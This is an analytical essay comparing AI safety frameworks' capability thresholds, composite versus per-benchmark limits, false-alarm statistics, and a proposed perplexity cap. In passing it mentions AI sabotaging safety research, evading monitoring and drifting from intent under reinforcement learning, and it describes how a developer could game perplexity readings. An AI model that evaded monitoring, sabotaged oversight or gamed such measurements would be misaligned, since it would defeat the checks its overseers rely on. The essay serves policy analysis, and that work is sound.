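AI developers' published safety frameworks mostly set limits for one danger at a time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025, quotes nine developers' general definitions of capability thresholds and, for most of them, the definition of dangerous help with biological weapons. None of these definitions uses a sum of normalised scores. Most of the twelve developers don't rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, though xAI and Magic do.

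### A limit on every benchmark

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that developers of less advanced models can fill in for themselves, has an unusually explicit decision rule. A developer that adopts the policy considers a model safe from catastrophic risks as long as the model scores below a limit on every listed benchmark, both of general ability and of dangerous capabilities, and the developer has not trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

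METR leaves the limits blank but gives some scores as reference points, mostly from models of 2024:

| Area | Benchmark | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | GPT-4o 85.7%, o1 91.8% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | ProtocolQA | GPT-4o 57.4%, human expert 79% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | BioLP-Bench | GPT-4o 20%, average expert 38.4% |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
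| AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

Each limit is in its test's own units, so the developer doesn't need to normalise scores or decide how many points on one test equal a point on another.

Combining the two biology scores could change which models pass. Suppose a developer divides each score by the human experts' score on that test and averages the results. GPT-4o gets 0.73 on ProtocolQA and 0.52 on BioLP-Bench, an average of 0.62. A hypothetical model that scores only 25% on ProtocolQA but matches the experts' 38.4% on BioLP-Bench gets 0.32 and 1.00, an average of 0.66. If the limit on the average is 0.70, both models are under the limit and pass. If the raw scores have separate limits of 60% on ProtocolQA and 30% on BioLP-Bench, GPT-4o still passes but the hypothetical model fails, because its low ProtocolQA score can no longer offset its expert-level BioLP-Bench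 score.

When a model reaches a limit, the developer has to switch to stricter measures, but the model isn't banned outright. The first measure is more thorough testing for hazardous capabilities, which can include controlled trials like those described earlier, with people who have no expertise in weapons. If the model can help with chemical or biological weapons, the developer needs safeguards that withstand misuse before releasing it to the public. If the model can automate AI research, the developer needs a reviewed argument that it won't cause unacceptable outcomes such as sabotaging safety research, even if only the developer's own staff will use it. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities, it has to stop developing more capable models until it can.

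Developers use the cheap benchmarks only to choose which models need a closer look. If a harmless model exceeds a limit, the developer only does some extra testing. It is much more serious if a dangerous model stays below every limit, because it then skips that testing altogether. METR therefore advises setting the limits for dangerous capabilities well below the scores of human experts and the reference models.

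Under the template, a developer may sometimes argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it is less capable overall than another model that has already passed the full tests. A general capability index like the ECI could support that argument, but a specialised model can have a modest index score and still be dangerous in its own field, as the earlier virology example showed.

### What the largest developers commit to

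Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds in words. The table shows the versions METR compared in December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its version.

| Framework | Risks covered | A threshold for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
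| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with no generative AI |

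These thresholds describe what somebody could do with the model, which no benchmark measures directly. A virology score, for example, is only evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing. That flexibility also means two reviewers can look at the same scores and disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

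OpenAI and Google DeepMind have something like an anchor. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, which won't change, so a new model can't move that baseline as it can move the mean of a reference set. Under Meta's framework, the test is instead whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. That seems to depend on what else is available, so the same model could be over Meta's threshold this year and under it next year, once rival models have caught up.

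Most of the frameworks also distinguish several levels of danger. In OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, a model reached the level above the one in the table if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. An average of results across biology, cybersecurity and AI research would not show which of these levels a model had reached, or which safeguards it needed.

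Regulators also want developers to set risk thresholds. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A single score combining all the risks couldn't satisfy that commitment by itself. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose what form those thresholds take.

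### How AILuminate sets its grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does turn safety results into a single grade. It sends a system prompts in twelve categories of hazard and measures the share of responses that violate its safety standard. Version 1.0, from December 2024, compares this share with that of a reference system built from smaller, openly accessible models:

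| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all responses |
| Very good | Under half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade has a fixed limit; the others depend on the reference system's violation rate. If the reference system violates the standard in 4% of responses, a model with a rate of 3.5% is graded "good". If MLCommons later adopted a safer reference with a rate of 2%, the same model would be graded only "fair".

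AILuminate's categories already share a unit, the percentage of violating responses, so combining them doesn't require min-max or z-score normalisation. But low rates in some categories can still offset a high rate in another. Suppose each of the 12 categories has the same number of prompts, and a model violates the standard in 12% of responses about weapons but in none of the others. Its overall rate is 1%, so it would be graded "very good" against a reference rate of 4%. AILuminate also grades each category separately, and those grades would be a better basis for a developer's release rule.

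### The case for one number

An outsider can recalculate a composite score from published results, and a board or regulator can compare it with a single limit. If the formula includes every test, the developer can't report only the ones that went well.

However, separate limits offer the same protection if the developer publishes the list of tests and limits in advance. A composite also gives the developer new choices, such as which models to include in the reference set. In the earlier example, adding the weak model D moved model A from below the release threshold to above it.

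The better reason to use a composite is that averaging reduces noise. A model that is slightly worse than it should be on all ten tests may stay within each test's limit, even though the ten small shortfalls together are strong evidence that something is wrong.

### False alarms under separate limits

When each test has its own limit, adding tests also raises the chance of stopping a harmless model. Suppose a developer sets each limit so that a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing that test. If the results are independent, the model has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of passing ten tests, so a rule that requires it to pass them all stops it 40% of the time. With 20 tests, the rule stops it 64% of the time.

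Real tests aren't independent. The figure could be as low as 5% if all ten failed the same models, or as high as 50% if they tended to fail different ones, as tests of over-refusal and under-refusal might.

The developer can reduce false alarms by making each limit more lenient. With the Bonferroni correction, the developer divides the 5% by ten, giving each test a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. This guarantees that the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, however the tests are related. If the tests are independent, a rate of about 0.51% each gives a 5% chance overall.

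This makes dangerous models harder to catch. The table shows how often three rules would stop four kinds of model, assuming that harmless models' scores on each test follow a bell curve and that the tests are independent.

| Model | Ten limits, 5% false alarms each | Ten limits, 5% false alarms in total | Average of ten z-scores, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 standard deviations worse on one test | 77% | 32% | 16% |
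| 4 standard deviations worse on one test | 99% | 93% | 35% |
| 1 standard deviation worse on every test | 95% | 45% | 94% |

With the same number of false alarms, separate limits for each test are much better than an average at catching a severe failure on one test, but much worse at catching a model that is moderately worse on everything. The better rule depends on which kind of model worries the developer more. For weapons and cyberattacks, a single severe failure is the bigger worry, because an attacker will use the model for whatever it does best. For a trait that many tests measure, such as a general tendency to comply with harmful requests, an average makes more sense.

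A developer can also divide the allowed false alarms unequally among the tests. If the weapons test gets 3% and the other nine share the remaining 2% equally, the weapons test alone has a 55% chance of catching a model that is 2 standard deviations worse on it, compared with 28% under an equal split. For each of the other nine tests, the chance of catching a decline of the same size drops from 28% to 20%. Somebody has to decide that weapons matter more, but they don't have to decide how many points of over-refusal would make up for a point of weapons knowledge.

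Another option is to repeat a failed test with new questions and stop the model only if it fails twice. If errors come only from the random choice of questions, the false-alarm rate per test falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across ten tests is about 2.5%. A model that is 2 standard deviations worse on one test fails it twice 41% of the time. This is a better trade-off than making the limit more lenient, but it requires more testing and doesn't help when a test wrongly fails a harmless model for the same reason each time.

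METR's template suggests an easier remedy, which is to make the first consequence of failing mild. Most developers would not tolerate a 40% chance of an unnecessary ban, but the same chance of some unnecessary extra testing may be reasonable if it means missing fewer dangerous models.

All these calculations assume that the developer knows how harmless models score. With only a dozen or so unlabelled models, the false-alarm rates would be rough guesses.

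### Scores, harm and acceptable risk

A limit also has to correspond to some amount of harm. Yu and colleagues' point from their review of 210 safety benchmarks, that half the toxicity score need not mean half the harm, applies equally to attack success rates. Suppose an attacker can make 100 independent attempts and needs only one to succeed:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
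|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Lowering the rate from 50% to 49% does almost nothing against this attacker, while lowering it from 2% to 1% prevents about a quarter of the successes. Both are one-point improvements, so any composite that only shifts and stretches the scores counts them equally. Halving the rate halves the attacker's chance of success only when the rate is already very low.

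To turn such a table into a limit, the developer needs a *risk tolerance*, which is how much risk it will accept. A developer that accepts a 1% chance that this attacker succeeds would set the limit at 0.01% per attempt, while one that accepts a 63% chance would set it at 1%. The nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 and found that they generally fail to define their risk tolerances in numbers. In the passages METR quotes, for example, Anthropic's version 2.2 aimed for "acceptable levels" of risk, and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. Without a number for the tolerance, an outsider can't tell whether a limit is strict or lax, and no normalisation method can supply that number.

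### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit based largely on one measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use *perplexity* to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and researchers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ)

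Here N is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI measures it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The result is also called pretraining loss.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan as "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't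 say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

In principle, perplexity avoids most of the problems with composite scores. OpenAI measures all its models on the same fixed text, so there is no reference set, and a new model can't change an older one's result. Perplexity is also a single measure, so nobody has to decide how many points on one test make up for points lost on another. If a limit on perplexity fails to separate more capable models from less capable ones, the cause is something other than normalisation.

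overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace but only about five months at the later one, which leaves little time to agree on a limit between those two values.

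Equal drops in log-perplexity don't represent equal gains in capability, so a sevenfold acceleration in log-perplexity doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports Pachocki's own warning about this. Some of any text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is, and small improvements near the floor may bring large gains in intelligence. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

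### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. The main reason is that loss doesn't depend on *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

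Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but their index scores differ by 15.5 points, about six times the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

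GPT-4.5 and o3 are a more serious problem for a limit, because loss and the index rank them in opposite orders. Suppose the rule requires stronger safeguards for any model with a loss below 0.89. GPT-4.5 needs them and o3 doesn't, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Changing the limit can't fix this, because any limit on loss that covers o3 also covers GPT-4.5.

The comparison isn't neutral, since Anthropic built the index from benchmarks it chose, many of them private. It also uses one summary number to evaluate another. But the choice of benchmarks alone can't explain a gap as large as 15.5 points between two models with the same loss, and the gap matches what people saw when they used GPT-4o and o1.

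OpenAI has a reasonable answer. Pachocki thinks later training draws out abilities that the model already gained in pretraining. If so, GPT-4.5's lower loss shows greater potential, and a limit on loss would control what a developer could eventually get out of a model rather than what it can do at release. Such a limit would be useful for pacing development but less useful for a release decision, which concerns the model people are about to use.

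### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

Kaplan's figures show that capability can vary at a given loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast capability rises over time when loss is held fixed. The study used 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed log-perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models with published weights improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that improvement would have occurred even if perplexity had not changed.

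A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the rate of progress, but it would not keep capability below any fixed level. After three years at 6.9 points a year, a model at the cap would score about 21 points higher, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. A regulator who wanted the cap to allow the same level of capability each year would have to keep tightening it.

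The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only nineteen models, and Ivanov doesn't know whether it applies to the leading developers' unpublished models. The data also come from a period without a cap. If developers couldn't improve pretraining, they would probably spend more on reinforcement learning, and capability at a fixed perplexity would rise faster than it did in these data.

Kaplan expects this shift too and considers it dangerous. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, he argues that reinforcement learning is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. So a limit on one measurement could make development less safe by encouraging developers to improve models in ways that aren't measured.

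### Comparing and gaming perplexity

The perplexity limit also has a version of the normalisation problem when it covers more than one developer. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each developer measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their heights. A common limit of 0.70 would therefore set a different standard for each company.

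Part of the difference comes from how each model divides text into tokens. A model with a loss of 0.80 per token and an average of four characters per token has a loss of 0.20 per character. A model with a loss of 0.95 per token and an average of five characters per token has a loss of 0.19 per character, so it does slightly better despite its higher loss per token. Ivanov corrected for this and measured all the models on the same collections of recent text. Developers could do the same if they agreed on the text and kept it out of their training data.

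The choice of text may matter less than critics feared. OpenAI used text from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models may do well on it only because developers now train them more on code, but Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same developer, which don't require a common scale.

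Cheating is harder to prevent here than on most benchmarks, because a developer would want to make its model look worse, which is easier than making it look better. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

A subtler trick would be to move a tenth of the probability at every step to tokens that never occur. This multiplies the probability of every real token by 0.9 and adds 0.105 to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.76 would then appear to be at about 0.865, close to GPT-4.5. The real tokens would still be ranked in the same order, so the developer could ignore the others when using the model. An inspector with access to the model would notice this, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet provide for inspections.

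Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer could set a separate limit on each. The four have no common unit, and Kaplan's objections to loss would apply to any formula that let a reassuring loss offset a worrying ability to evade monitoring.
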